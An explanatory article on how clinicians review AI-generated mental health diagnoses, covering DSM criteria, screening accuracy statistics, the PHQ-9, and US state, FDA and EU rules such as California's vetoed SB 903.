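# Professional review of AI-generated psychological diagnoses, and what AI screening tools may claim compared with self-report questionnaires

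## What a diagnosis is and what it means to validate one

AI tools now interview people about their mental health, score what they say or write, and suggest diagnoses. "AI output" means any score, likelihood, suggested diagnosis or written report that a tool produces about someone's mental health. Many professional bodies hold, and some laws require, that a licensed clinician must review AI output before it affects care. In this review, also called professional validation, the clinician checks the output against their own assessment of the person and then accepts, changes or rejects it. AI tools are usually compared with self-report scales, such as the PHQ-9 for depression. A self-report scale is a fixed questionnaire that people answer about themselves and that clinicians score by a published rule.

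How much protection professional review gives depends partly on the tools, and also on how clinicians reach a psychiatric diagnosis and how often they agree with each other.

### From symptoms to a diagnosis

No laboratory test establishes that a person has major depression. Clinicians work from written criteria, in the United States mostly those of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), whose current edition is the DSM-5-TR. UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024) reprints the list for depression. The person must have had at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, as a change from how they functioned before:

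- depressed mood
- loss of interest or pleasure
- a marked change in weight or appetite
- sleeping too little or too much
- agitation or slowing that other people can observe
- fatigue
- feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt
- trouble thinking, concentrating or deciding
- recurrent thoughts of death or suicide

One of the five has to be depressed mood or loss of interest.

The symptom count is only the first criterion. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or impair the person's life at work, at home or elsewhere. They must not be caused by a drug or a medical illness, or be better explained by a psychotic disorder such as schizophrenia. The person must also never have had a manic or hypomanic episode (a spell of abnormally high mood and energy), unless a substance or illness brought it on. Two people can therefore give identical answers about the past fortnight and receive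 different diagnoses if one of them had a manic episode ten years ago. When someone has just lost a spouse or a livelihood, the clinician must decide whether the diagnosis applies, taking into account the person's history and how their culture expresses grief.

HMP Global Learning Network's *Six Steps to Better DSM-5 Differential Diagnosis* summarises a 2014 talk in which Michael First, a Columbia University psychiatrist, described how a clinician reaches a diagnosis. The clinician begins by considering whether the patient is feigning, though First would raise that suspicion only in certain settings. The second step is to consider substances, which First said can produce virtually any psychiatric picture. The clinician asks the patient, may ask the family, looks for signs of intoxication, orders laboratory tests and reviews the medication list. The third step is to consider physical illness.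 An underactive or overactive thyroid can cause depression, and warning signs include a first manic episode in an elderly person and mild depression with severe memory or weight loss. The clinician chooses among the psychiatric disorders only at the fourth step. The fifth step is for people whose symptoms cause trouble but fall short of any full disorder. At the last step, the clinician decides whether there is a disorder at all, which First called a judgement call. Uncomplicated mourning, for example, hurts a great deal but is not a mental disorder. American Psychiatric Association Publishing's *DSM-5-TR Handbook of Differential Diagnosis*, the current edition, still uses a six-step framework.

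A good part of this work relies on things a patient's own answers cannot supply, such as a blood test or a relative's account.

### Screening, triage, diagnosis and monitoring

Most instruments in mental health are used for screening, triage or monitoring rather than diagnosis. Screening looks for people who may have a disorder and need a full assessment. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) recommends screening for adults who have no diagnosed mental disorder and no recognisable signs of depression, with further assessment after every positive result to confirm the diagnosis. Triage sorts people who have already asked for help, by urgency and by the service they need. Diagnosis names the disorder. Monitoring tracks symptoms over time in someone a clinician has already assessed.

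*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (2026), a guide for primary care doctors, gives an example of monitoring. A 27-year-old paralegal was being treated for generalised anxiety disorder. Between visits, her anxiety score rose from 6 to 16 and her PHQ-9 score rose from 5 to 14. Her doctor can conclude from these scores that something has got worse, but not that she now has major depression as well, and she still enjoyed her usual activities.

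The four uses are easy to confuse because one number can serve all of them. Regulators therefore emphasize a tool's intended use, meaning the purpose, users and patients for which its maker or a regulator says people may use it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that advisers discussing generative AI for mental health warned against products drifting from their intended use.

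### Four kinds of tool

The AI interview comes closest to what a clinician does. In *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health*, Sikström, Boehme and colleagues (2025) describe one they built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and tried on 303 people. The model opened with broad questions and formed a hypothesis about the person's condition. It then went through the DSM-5 criteria for that condition one at a time, following up on unclear answers. Finally, using only the conversation, it estimated how likely the person was to meet the criteria for each of nine disorders. Participants did not see these estimates, and the researchers counted 50% or more as a positive.

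Other models score how a person speaks or writes. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool to Detect Depression* (Mazur, 2025) examined a tool from the company Kintsugi that takes a speech sample and detects signals consistent with depression. The trial listing in BiotechHunter's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study* restricts the device to care providers with a licence to screen for depression, and rules out using it in place of a complete evaluation. A voice score gives a reviewer no symptoms to check, whereas an interview transcript shows which ones the person reported.

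Questionnaire-based classifiers predict a category from fixed-choice answers. *A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care* (Ni and Jia, 2025) lists one that diagnosed mental disorders with 89% accuracy from 28 questions. Such a tool uses the same kind of answers as a self-report scale but learns its scoring rule from data.

Tools that draft clinical notes are often called scribes. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (2026) classes clinical summaries as "information synthesis", separate from tools that assess people. In practice, the difference is small. The Australian Psychological Society quotes a psychologist's warning that some scribes now suggest next steps for a client, and that clinicians may start to rely on these suggestions.

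A single system can also give different readers different outputs. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) describes a tool with two modes. Clinicians see a ranked list of possible diagnoses, with the evidence for each criterion and a confidence indicator. Patients who screen themselves get structured feedback without raw diagnostic labels. If they mention suicide, the tool shows prompts that direct them to human help.

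### Measuring how often a tool is right

Four statistics recur in the evidence.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of people with a disorder whom a tool flags. Medical Economics (2025) gave 71% for the Kintsugi model, so it misses 29 of every 100 depressed people.
- **Specificity** is the share of people without the disorder whom the tool clears. For the same model it was 74%, so it wrongly flags 26 of every 100 people who are not depressed.
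- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged people who have the disorder. PsyPost's *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* reported roughly 40% for general chatbots on written cases, or three wrong diagnoses for every two right ones.
- **Cohen's kappa** is agreement between two judgements after allowing for chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance alone would give. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, two interviews agreed about major depression for 54 of 60 people, which is 90% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.77.

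Positive predictive value depends on how common the disorder is, and this catches people out. Writing *p* for the share of people who have the disorder:

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

According to the US Preventive Services Task Force, 7.8% of US adults had a major depressive episode in 2019. At that rate, 78 of 1,000 adults would be depressed. Based on the voice model's figures, the tool would flag 55 of them and 240 of the other 922, so about 19% of the people it flags would be depressed. In a clinic where half the patients are depressed, about 73% of the people flagged by the same tool with the same settings would be depressed.

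In the kappa example, each of the two interviews led to a depression diagnosis for 20 of the 60 people. Two interviewers assigning 20 diagnoses each at random would agree 56% of the time, mostly that a person did not have depression. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.90 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.77.

All of these figures depend on a reference standard, the judgement a study uses to count an output as right or wrong. For the voice model it was a PHQ-9 score above 9, so its 71% measures agreement with a questionnaire. Sikström and colleagues used diagnoses that participants said a clinician had given them. Clinicians' own diagnoses can be an unreliable standard. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports how well two clinicians at each of eleven academic centres agreed when they separately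 interviewed the same patients in their usual way, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but 0.28 for major depression, and only 0.13 for major depression at one site. David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, told Psychiatric News (2012) that depression and anxiety can fluctuate over several weeks, which would lower agreement between separate interviews. This is plausible but unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the trials also showed wide differences between sites.

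Agreement on a diagnosis also doesn't make it valid. As the field trial report points out, doctors could agree perfectly on who has a fever without having identified a single disease.

### The argument for review

Professional bodies tend to state their position briefly. The American College of Physicians, for instance, treats AI as "augmented" intelligence and no substitute for a physician's judgement, as Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) reported. Spelled out, the case for review has four premises:

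1. AI outputs are sometimes wrong.
2. Wrong outputs harm people.
3. A clinician has information and duties that the tool lacks.
4. Review catches enough errors to be worth its cost.

If all four hold, a clinician should review an AI output before it affects care. They need quite different kinds of evidence.

AI outputs are sometimes wrong, since no test in this field has perfect specificity. Researchers estimate how often by testing the models on written cases and in studies with patients. These estimates go out of date quickly, because newer models have often replaced the ones tested by the time the results are published.

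The harm from wrong screening results is partly inferred. Patient Care Online's *USPSTF* lists needless referral and treatment, labelling, anxiety and stigma as possible effects of a false positive. A false negative leaves someone untreated. The US Preventive Services Task Force found inadequate direct evidence on the harms of depression screening, even for ordinary questionnaires. Complaints and case records can show that a harm happened, but they give little idea of how common it is.

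The premise concerns both duties, which law and professional codes set, and information. The FDA committee wanted a clinician to evaluate a patient fully before prescribing an AI therapy device, including for substance use and metabolic conditions that can produce psychiatric symptoms. These checks are First's second and third steps, and they can require blood samples, which a chatbot cannot take. But a clinician has this advantage only if they see the patient. One who only reads a transcript before signing has no more information than the tool had. The same is true in tests on written cases, where neither the clinician nor the tool can examine or question the patient.

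The argument depends mostly on the last premise. Reviewers correct some wrong outputs, but they also overrule some right ones. Suppose a tool is wrong about 10 people in 100, and the reviewer catches half of those errors but wrongly changes 5% of the correct outputs. Review then removes 5 errors and adds 4.5. If the tool improves until it is wrong about 5 people in 100 and the reviewer stays the same, review removes 2.5 errors and adds 4.75, so it leaves patients worse off. These rates are invented, and finding the real ones requires experiments on clinicians and records from working services. The low agreement between clinicians on depression is a reason not to assume that the real rates are favourable.

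Review also takes clinicians' time. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 AI coaching conversations, calls clinician review of every message impractical and warns that fatigue leads to errors. Diagnostic tools produce far fewer items to review, perhaps one report per patient, but each takes longer to check properly. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* (2025) asks whether there must always be a human in the loop, but its contributors were not asked to agree on an answer.

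### Two meanings of "validation"

Much confusion in this debate comes from the different meanings of "validate". Researchers validate a tool by running it on many people, comparing the results with a reference standard and reporting figures such as sensitivity. When clinicians validate an output, they decide whether one person's result holds for that person. Lagasse (2025) uses this second sense in *AMA says doctors should be at the forefront of AI*, reporting that the American Medical Association wants physicians to review and validate AI outputs. Sikström and colleagues use both senses and add a third, as the name of the phase in which the model checks its own hypothesis.

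Neither kind of validation can replace the other. A study yields rates for a group. If 73% of the people a tool flags are depressed, a clinician with one flagged patient still has to find out whether that patient is among the other 27%. The rates also describe only the people in the study. Sikström and colleagues recruited adults online whose first language was English, so their results provide little evidence about a frightened teenager in an emergency department. A benchmark test is weaker evidence than a study with patients. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), which tests whether models can identify when a case lacks the evidence for a diagnosis, cautions against reading a good score as proof of clinical safety.

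A review settles one case and produces an error rate only if someone records the corrections. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) proposes a platform where clinicians evaluate AI intake interviews as ongoing quality control, which would turn individual judgements into evidence about the tool. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that the tool is accurate, because a clinician who approves 98 reports out of 100 may have stopped reading them closely.

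## What laws, device rules and professional codes require

Most American law on reviewing AI output in mental health care is state law, because the states license clinicians. One state may require a psychologist's approval for anything a model suggests, while another state's only specific requirement is that the chatbot's supplier tell users they are talking to a machine. The FDA also regulates some of the tools as medical devices, and professional associations set rules for their members.

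### Illinois: approval for treatment plans, a ban on AI interviews

The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act took effect in Illinois in August 2025. It forbids licensed professionals to let AI generate "therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without review and approval". The clause doesn't mention diagnoses, but the act elsewhere defines therapy services to include diagnosing people. A court might therefore treat a suggested diagnosis as a therapeutic recommendation, though the wording leaves this unclear.

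The act bans AI interviews in clinical settings. A licensed professional may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or interact directly with clients in "therapeutic communication". Therapeutic communication covers any exchange in a clinical or professional setting that is meant to diagnose someone. A psychologist in Chicago therefore can't have a model interview a new client about symptoms, even if she reads the whole transcript and then does her own assessment. She could arguably give the model her own notes and ask which disorders to consider.

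The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so these limits apply to psychologists, counsellors and social workers but not to psychiatrists.

### California's attempt to cover diagnosis and screening

State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 903 in California in January 2026, under the same short title as the Illinois act. It went further on diagnosis. GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) reprints the final text, which listed five things that nobody could let AI do in psychotherapy, triage or screening "without review and approval by a licensed professional":

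- make therapeutic decisions
- interact directly with patients in order to diagnose or treat them, unless the FDA had approved or cleared the tool for that use and it complied with federal health privacy law
- generate therapeutic recommendations, assessment results, diagnoses or treatment plans
- detect emotions or mental states
- perform triage or screening

The bill defined triage or screening as assessing someone's symptoms to decide how urgent their need for psychotherapy services is, what kind of need it is, or what level of care fits. That definition would have covered most of what an intake chatbot does, as well as many tools that never name a disorder.

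The approval rule was looser than the version it replaced. *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a 1 July hearing, describes the June version of the bill. Under that version, a clinician's approval could permit only recommendations, assessment results, diagnoses and treatment plans, while AI triage and emotion detection were banned outright. Padilla agreed to put "without review and approval" before the whole list, which allowed triage and emotion detection if a clinician reviewed and approved them. He also agreed to delete a blanket exemption for FDA-authorised tools. In the final text, FDA clearance let a tool communicate with patients without approval, but a clinician still had to approve any diagnosis it produced.

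The bill's scope also widened. The official digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026) show that its early versions restricted licensed professionals. The final version restricted any "individual, corporation, or entity". A company running an intake chatbot would have needed a clinician to approve the results.

That clinician had to belong to one of several listed groups, including psychologists, clinical social workers, marriage and family therapists, professional counsellors, psychiatric nurses and supervised trainees. A physician qualified only if they devoted a substantial portion of their time to psychiatry, or if the patient reasonably believed they did. As written, the rule would have allowed a counselling trainee, but not most family doctors, to approve an AI screening result. The drafters may not have intended this, but it would have made the rule hard to follow in family doctors'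 surgeries, where much depression screening happens.

The final text treated self-report scales differently from AI judgements. Without prior approval, software could give someone a standardised questionnaire, score it by the published rules and send the answers and score to a licensed professional. It needed approval to use the score to assess or advise on the person's condition or to decide how urgently they needed care. For example, a program could report that someone scored 14 on the PHQ-9, but it needed approval to conclude that they should see a psychiatrist within a week. It is less clear whether it could attach the questionnaire's usual label for a 14, "moderate depression", without approval.

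Two other exceptions let AI handle appointments and suggest that people who described serious mental health concerns talk to a licensed professional. Neither exception mentions crisis lines, so a strict reader could class "call this number now" as a judgement of urgency, which would have needed a clinician's approval first.

### Who answers for a mistake

SB 903 required licensed professionals who used AI to make sure that they, and anyone they supervised, used it in a clinically appropriate way. Employers that required or authorised the AI had to deploy it lawfully and direct staff to use it lawfully.

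The bill also barred licensing boards from disciplining a clinician for a violation that resulted solely from how a tool worked, if an employer had "expressly or effectively" required the tool. For example, if a clinic bought an intake system that sent patients a diagnosis before anyone could review it, the clinic would have been responsible rather than the psychologist on duty.

This protection applied only to enforcement under the bill, so a patient could still have sued the psychologist for negligence. The word "solely" would also have limited the protection, because a psychologist who had time to read a wrong report and approved it anyway would have contributed to the violation. A heavy caseload was not among the listed excuses.

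Employers were harder to police. The California State Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses the state's therapists, counsellors and clinical social workers, reviewed the July text in its *Bill Analysis* (2026). Its staff could not tell who would have jurisdiction over an employer, or which board would act against a chatbot that offered therapy without claiming to belong to a particular profession. The final version let the director of the state's consumer affairs department pick the board when jurisdiction was unclear, but it did not give the boards a new way to investigate companies that hold no licence.

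According to Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), a second California bill, AB 2575, would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding an AI tool. It would also have limited defendants' ability to blame a clinician for failing to override the AI. A review requirement can strengthen that defence, because the more firmly the law makes the clinician the final check, the easier it is for a hospital or software company to argue that the clinician should have caught the error.

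Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. He objected that its retaliation rules would have had the state's Labor Commissioner deciding questions of clinical standards. Nonalgorithmic points out that his message does not discuss the liability defence, so his view of it is unknown. Because of the veto, existing liability rules still apply. In a negligence case, a court generally asks whether a reasonably careful clinician would have done the same, and "the software suggested it" is unlikely to be a sufficient answer.

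### The veto of SB 903

The Assembly voted 74–1 for SB 903 on 30 August, and the Senate voted 40–0 for it the next day (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). Newsom vetoed it on 30 September, the same day as AB 2575.

According to Nonalgorithmic, Newsom objected in his veto message to how far the bill's restrictions reached, including the need for direct approval of routine screening determinations, and invited further work on protecting professional judgement without the bill's full set of requirements. He did not reject clinical review as such. Since the final text already let software score a questionnaire unsupervised, his objection must be about the next step, where a tool is used to interpret a person's result or decide where to send them.

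Newsom signed a milder bill, AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when decision-support software informs care. It also bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licensed people. Unlike SB 903, which would have required someone to approve each diagnosis or screening result, AB 1979 leaves facilities to work out which steps are reasonable. A hospital might meet that standard with training and an override button. Newsom also signed SB 503, which requires developers and users of health AI to identify and reduce certain risks of bias.

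### Review, claims and disclosure in other laws

State laws on AI in mental health care regulate different things, which is one reason counts of "AI therapy laws" vary. Some require a clinician to review the AI's output. Others restrict what a company may claim about its product or require it to disclose that AI is involved.

Texas has a law specifically on AI diagnosis, though it covers all of medicine. Under SB 1188, in force since September 2025, health care practitioners may use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations based on a patient's record, if they act within the scope of their licence, no other law prohibits the use, and they review all records created with AI to the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they use AI. The required review is of the record, so a doctor could check that a note is complete and accurately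 reports the conversation without asking whether the diagnosis is right.

Nevada's AB 406, also from 2025, is closer to the Illinois act. It prohibits licensed providers from using AI in direct mental health care. They may use it for administrative work but must independently review the accuracy of its output. The law also bars companies from claiming that their AI systems can provide professional mental health care.

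California's AB 489, in effect since January 2026, prohibits AI products from implying that their advice, reports or assessments come from a licensed person. The state's Board of Behavioral Sciences notes that each use of a prohibited term counts as a separate violation. An app can comply by changing its wording without changing its diagnoses.

Utah's HB 452 requires suppliers of mental health chatbots to disclose that the user is talking to AI, and restricts what they do with users' data. California requires clinics to label AI-written messages about a patient's clinical information and explain how to reach a human. That duty ends once a licensed provider has reviewed the message, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026). So even after a quick review, the clinic doesn't have to tell the patient that AI wrote the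 text.

| Law | Main requirement | Does it name diagnosis? | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act (2025) | Approval of AI recommendations and treatment plans; no AI interviews in clinical settings | Not in the approval clause | Licensed therapists, not physicians |
| California SB 903 (vetoed 2026) | Approval of AI diagnoses, assessment results, triage and screening | Yes | Anyone providing these services |
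| California AB 1979 (signed 2026) | Reasonable steps to protect clinicians' judgement | Only as a function reserved to licensees | Health facilities |
| Texas SB 1188 (2025) | Review of records made with AI; disclosure to patients | Yes | Health care practitioners |
| Nevada AB 406 (2025) | No AI in direct care; review of administrative output; limits on claims | No | Providers and AI companies |
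| California AB 489 (2025) | No implying that a licensed person gives the advice | No | AI developers and deployers |
| Utah HB 452 (2025) | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI | No | Chatbot suppliers |

### Device rules

The FDA regulates products, so its rules apply to makers and do not require psychologists to check anything. However, professional review helps determine whether software counts as a medical device under those rules.

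A 2016 federal law exempts decision-support software from device regulation if the software meets four conditions. It must not analyse a medical image or a signal from a measuring instrument. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as a patient's record. It must support a health care professional, rather than a patient, with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

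The last two conditions exclude many mental health tools. A chatbot that tells a user they probably have bipolar disorder is advising a patient, so it can't qualify, however clear its reasoning. Kintsugi's voice score may not meet the first condition and is even less likely to meet the fourth, because it shows no symptoms. A program that lists possible diagnoses for a psychiatrist, with the patient's statements beside each criterion, is much more likely to qualify. Under guidance issued in January 2026, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against otherwise qualifying software merely because it offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

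The fourth condition requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation. Software can meet it even if clinicians routinely accept recommendations without reviewing that basis.

A separate exemption covers low-risk wellness products that promote a healthy lifestyle and make no claim to diagnose or treat a disease. An app that helps people manage stress can qualify, but the same app comes under FDA oversight once its maker advertises that it detects depression. Because the exemption depends on the maker's stated purpose, FDA advisers warned in November 2025 about wellness products drifting into medical use.

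The United Kingdom's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, takes a similar approach to digital mental health technology. Under its 2025 guidance, whether software counts as a medical device depends on the purpose its maker intends and how much the software does. Software that only presents information is unlikely to count, but software that works out a likely diagnosis from someone's answers probably does.

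Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other information shows it is wrong. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As first adopted, the Act classified AI medical devices as high-risk if they needed an outside body's assessment before sale.

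Article 14 doesn't require a licensed clinician to approve each diagnosis. By contrast, for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, it generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14's duties don't apply yet, because in 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 in some cases and August 2028 in others.

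### Professional codes

Professional codes apply to clinicians whom no AI statute covers, and they focus less on the technology. Under Standard 9.09 of the American Psychological Association's 2017 ethics code, psychologists remain responsible for how they apply, interpret and use assessments, whether they score the tests themselves or use an automated service. They must also choose such services based on evidence that the program is valid. The association's 1986 guidelines on computer-based tests already applied the principle to software.

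Unlike most of the statutes, Standard 9.01 of the ethics code requires psychologists to base diagnostic statements on sufficient information and, in general, to conduct an adequate examination before giving an opinion on someone's psychological characteristics. Reading an AI transcript and signing the report would rarely meet that standard. A psychologist who never speaks to the patient could meet the literal requirement of "review and approval" in SB 903 and still breach the ethics code.

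The association's 2025 guidance on AI for health service psychologists applies these duties to current tools. It advises psychologists to evaluate AI output critically, keep responsibility for the final decision, tell patients about the AI, and get their consent. Such guidance is advisory, but a licensing board or court can use it as evidence of what a careful psychologist would have done.

*Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025) is a guidance letter prepared for the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Utah's licensing division. The letter also appears on the website of the Kansas board that regulates behavioural health professions. It advises therapists to review AI-generated text thoroughly before it enters a patient's record or a treatment decision, and to approach AI-suggested diagnoses with "reasonable doubt". It covers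 only tools used within a relationship between a patient and a licensed therapist, so it does not apply to someone who asks a chatbot about their mood at home.

The letter gives reviewers a better idea of what to look for than most of the statutes do, because it explains how models go wrong. Sometimes a model has learned a false pattern. If many women between 20 and 40 in its training data had postnatal depression, it might suggest that diagnosis for a 28-year-old woman who has never been pregnant. A clinician who reads the file can catch this. A therapist might also use a tool for a task its developer never trained it to do, such as summarising whole patient records with a program built to summarise therapy sessions. The summary may look fine but omit something critical, which the therapist will notice only by checking the record. In other cases the right answer depends on a fact that nobody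 gave the model, so the clinician has to ask the patient.

### Are the rules too vague, or too strict?

Critics of review requirements complain that the rules don't define review. SB 903 defined consent at length, specifying that hovering over or closing a piece of digital content does not count, but it did not define "review and approval", so a ten-second glance might have been enough. It is also unclear whether a clinician would approve a live conversation between a patient and a chatbot one message at a time or approve the whole tool once.

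An earlier draft allowed AI to analyse client progress data "subject to review by a licensed professional". The Board of Behavioral Sciences recommended requiring that a professional actually review the analysis, and the drafters made the change. The board also suggested they consider extending the requirement to AI-drafted psychotherapy notes, but they did not. An AI scribe could therefore have written a progress note that no one was expressly required to read, though any diagnosis the AI generated in the note would have needed approval.

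The second complaint is about access. In a joint letter quoted by the Assembly committee, the California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association argued that the bill would restrict screening and scheduling tools that direct patients to the right care. They also considered it redundant, because licensing law already stops unlicensed people and products from offering psychotherapy. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's own office, helps their case by reporting that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. If a professional must approve every AI triage decision, people in those areas may wait longer for the first step towards care.

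The bill's supporters replied that it did not prohibit AI and only kept a human in the loop. The California Psychological Association and the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists, two of its sponsors, wrote that AI tools cannot reliably recognise crises or the subtle cues that experienced clinicians catch. In their letter, they gave no error rates for either the tools or the clinicians to support this empirical claim. They had a stronger argument in accountability, because a licensed person, unlike a chatbot, answers to a board that can take away their licence.

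The objection that the bill is redundant seems weak for both medical and psychological practice, since licensing law governs who may practise but mostly does not specify what a licensed person must do with a model's suggestion. The objection about access is stronger, at least for screening. The final bill partly addressed it by exempting scheduling and questionnaire scoring. It would have done more by also exempting referrals to a crisis line or a first appointment, and by letting family doctors approve results.

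Reviewing a diagnosis is different because a wrong label can stay in someone's record for years and the clinician has less to approve. A legislature could make this review meaningful by requiring the clinician to examine the patient and record what they changed and why. That would clarify what review requires, but each review would take longer, and the state already has too few clinicians to do them.

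## What a questionnaire score may claim and what an AI output may claim

SB 903, the vetoed California bill, would have let software report a person's PHQ-9 score without a clinician's approval, but not use the score to judge their condition. Specialists in testing also separate a score from the conclusions people draw from it. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* sets out this principle. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education published the latest edition in 2014.

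### Validity belongs to a use of a score

The first chapter of the Standards, *Validity*, defines validity as how far evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. Under this definition, the same score can justify one conclusion and not another, so it is wrong to speak of "the validity of the test". In the chapter's example of a kindergarten readiness test, if children with high scores do better at kindergarten tasks, the scores predict readiness, and a school district might decide to keep low scorers out. But the low scorers may be the children who would gain most from kindergarten, so the district needs different evidence to claim that its policy is good for children.

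Similarly, a depression score may be good evidence that someone has many symptoms, much weaker evidence that they have major depression, and very little evidence about whether an antidepressant would help them.

Under the Standards, a test's developer has to provide evidence for the uses it recommends and warn people about likely uses it hasn't evaluated. Anyone who uses the scores in another way has to justify that use themselves. If a company sells a chatbot for tracking symptoms and a clinic uses it to decide who sees a psychiatrist, the clinic has to provide the evidence for that use. Regulators similarly judge a device by its intended use.

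The chapter also describes two ways a test can go wrong. It can leave out part of what it should measure, as an anxiety test does if it covers only physical reactions. Its scores can also be affected by something irrelevant, such as a person's habit of playing down their anxiety. Both problems affect questionnaires and AI outputs, though often for different reasons.

### From PRIME-MD to the PHQ-9

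The PHQ-9 comes from a longer procedure called PRIME-MD, which researchers developed in the early 1990s for general medical clinics. Patients filled in a 27-item page, and a clinician then asked structured follow-up questions about any disorder the page had flagged. According to the official manual, *Instructions for Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) and GAD-7 Measures*, the clinician needed five or six minutes for a patient with no disorder and about twice as long for a patient with one. That was too slow for busy clinics, so the developers put all the questions on a form that patients could complete alone. The depression part of that form is the PHQ-9.

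The nine items of the PHQ-9 match the nine DSM symptoms of depression. People rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total between 0 and 27. Scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, explain that they chose these numbers partly because clinicians could remember them easily, and that other cut points made no noticeable difference to their results. The boundary between "mild" and "moderate" is therefore mostly a convention.

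Clinicians can also score the form with an algorithm that follows the DSM more closely. It requires at least five symptoms on more than half the days, including low mood or loss of interest, but counts thoughts of death or self-harm however rare they are. Small changes to such a rule can greatly affect how many cases it catches. When the developers replaced yes-or-no answers with four frequencies, counting only "nearly every day" would have caught 37% of the people with major depression. Also counting "more than half the days" raised this to 73%.

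Neither a questionnaire nor an AI tool produces a diagnosis by itself. Kroenke and colleagues expected the clinician to rule out other explanations before making a diagnosis, as the DSM requires. *PHQ-9 Quick Depression Assessment*, an instruction sheet for health professionals, adds that the clinician should verify all the answers and consider how well the patient understood the questions. The questionnaire's instructions therefore called for professional review long before anyone applied that principle to AI.

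In a case from the PHQ manual, a 43-year-old woman who looks sad and has felt tired for a month scores 16, and her answers satisfy the algorithm. Her doctor diagnoses major depressive disorder only after asking about mania, illness, medication and bereavement. The doctor also asks about her suicidal thoughts and finds no significant risk.

### How accurate the PHQ-9 is

To test the new form, Kroenke and colleagues had a mental health professional interview 580 of the patients by telephone within 48 hours, without knowing their scores. A score of 10 or more had a sensitivity and a specificity of 88% for major depression. But only 41 of the 580 had major depression, and scores just above the cut-off were hard to interpret. Of the 48 people who scored between 10 and 14, 8 had major depression, 17 had a milder depressive disorder and 23 had no depressive disorder.

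In 2019, Levis, Benedetti and Thombs pooled the original data from 58 studies and found a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.85. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to 100 studies and 44,503 people. At the standard cut-off of 10, sensitivity and specificity were both 0.85.

These last figures come from the 47 studies whose reference standard was a semi-structured interview, in which a trained clinician can rephrase questions and use judgement. The same questionnaire's sensitivity was 0.85 in those studies but only 0.64 in studies that used fully structured interviews, which people without clinical training can read out word for word. It was 0.74 in studies that used the MINI, a brief structured interview. Negeri and colleagues attribute the gap to the structured interviews,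 which tend to diagnose depression in people who don't have it.

The cut-off is also a choice. A cut-off of 5 identifies 98% of people with major depression but correctly rules it out in only 53% of people without it, while a cut-off of 15 identifies 52% and rules out 96%. A cut-off of 10 gives the highest sum of the two percentages, but Negeri and colleagues see no clinical reason to prefer it for that reason alone. A clinic with long waiting lists might reasonably choose a higher cut-off.

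### What a positive result means in different clinics

Suppose 1,000 people complete the PHQ-9 and 10% of them have major depression. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.85, the form flags 85 of the 100 people with depression and 135 of the 900 without it. The positive predictive value is 85 / 220, or about 39%, so most of the people flagged do not have major depression.

If 30% of the 1,000 have major depression, the form flags 255 of the 300 who have it and 105 of the 700 who don't. The positive predictive value rises to 255 / 360, or about 71%, although neither the form nor the cut-off has changed.

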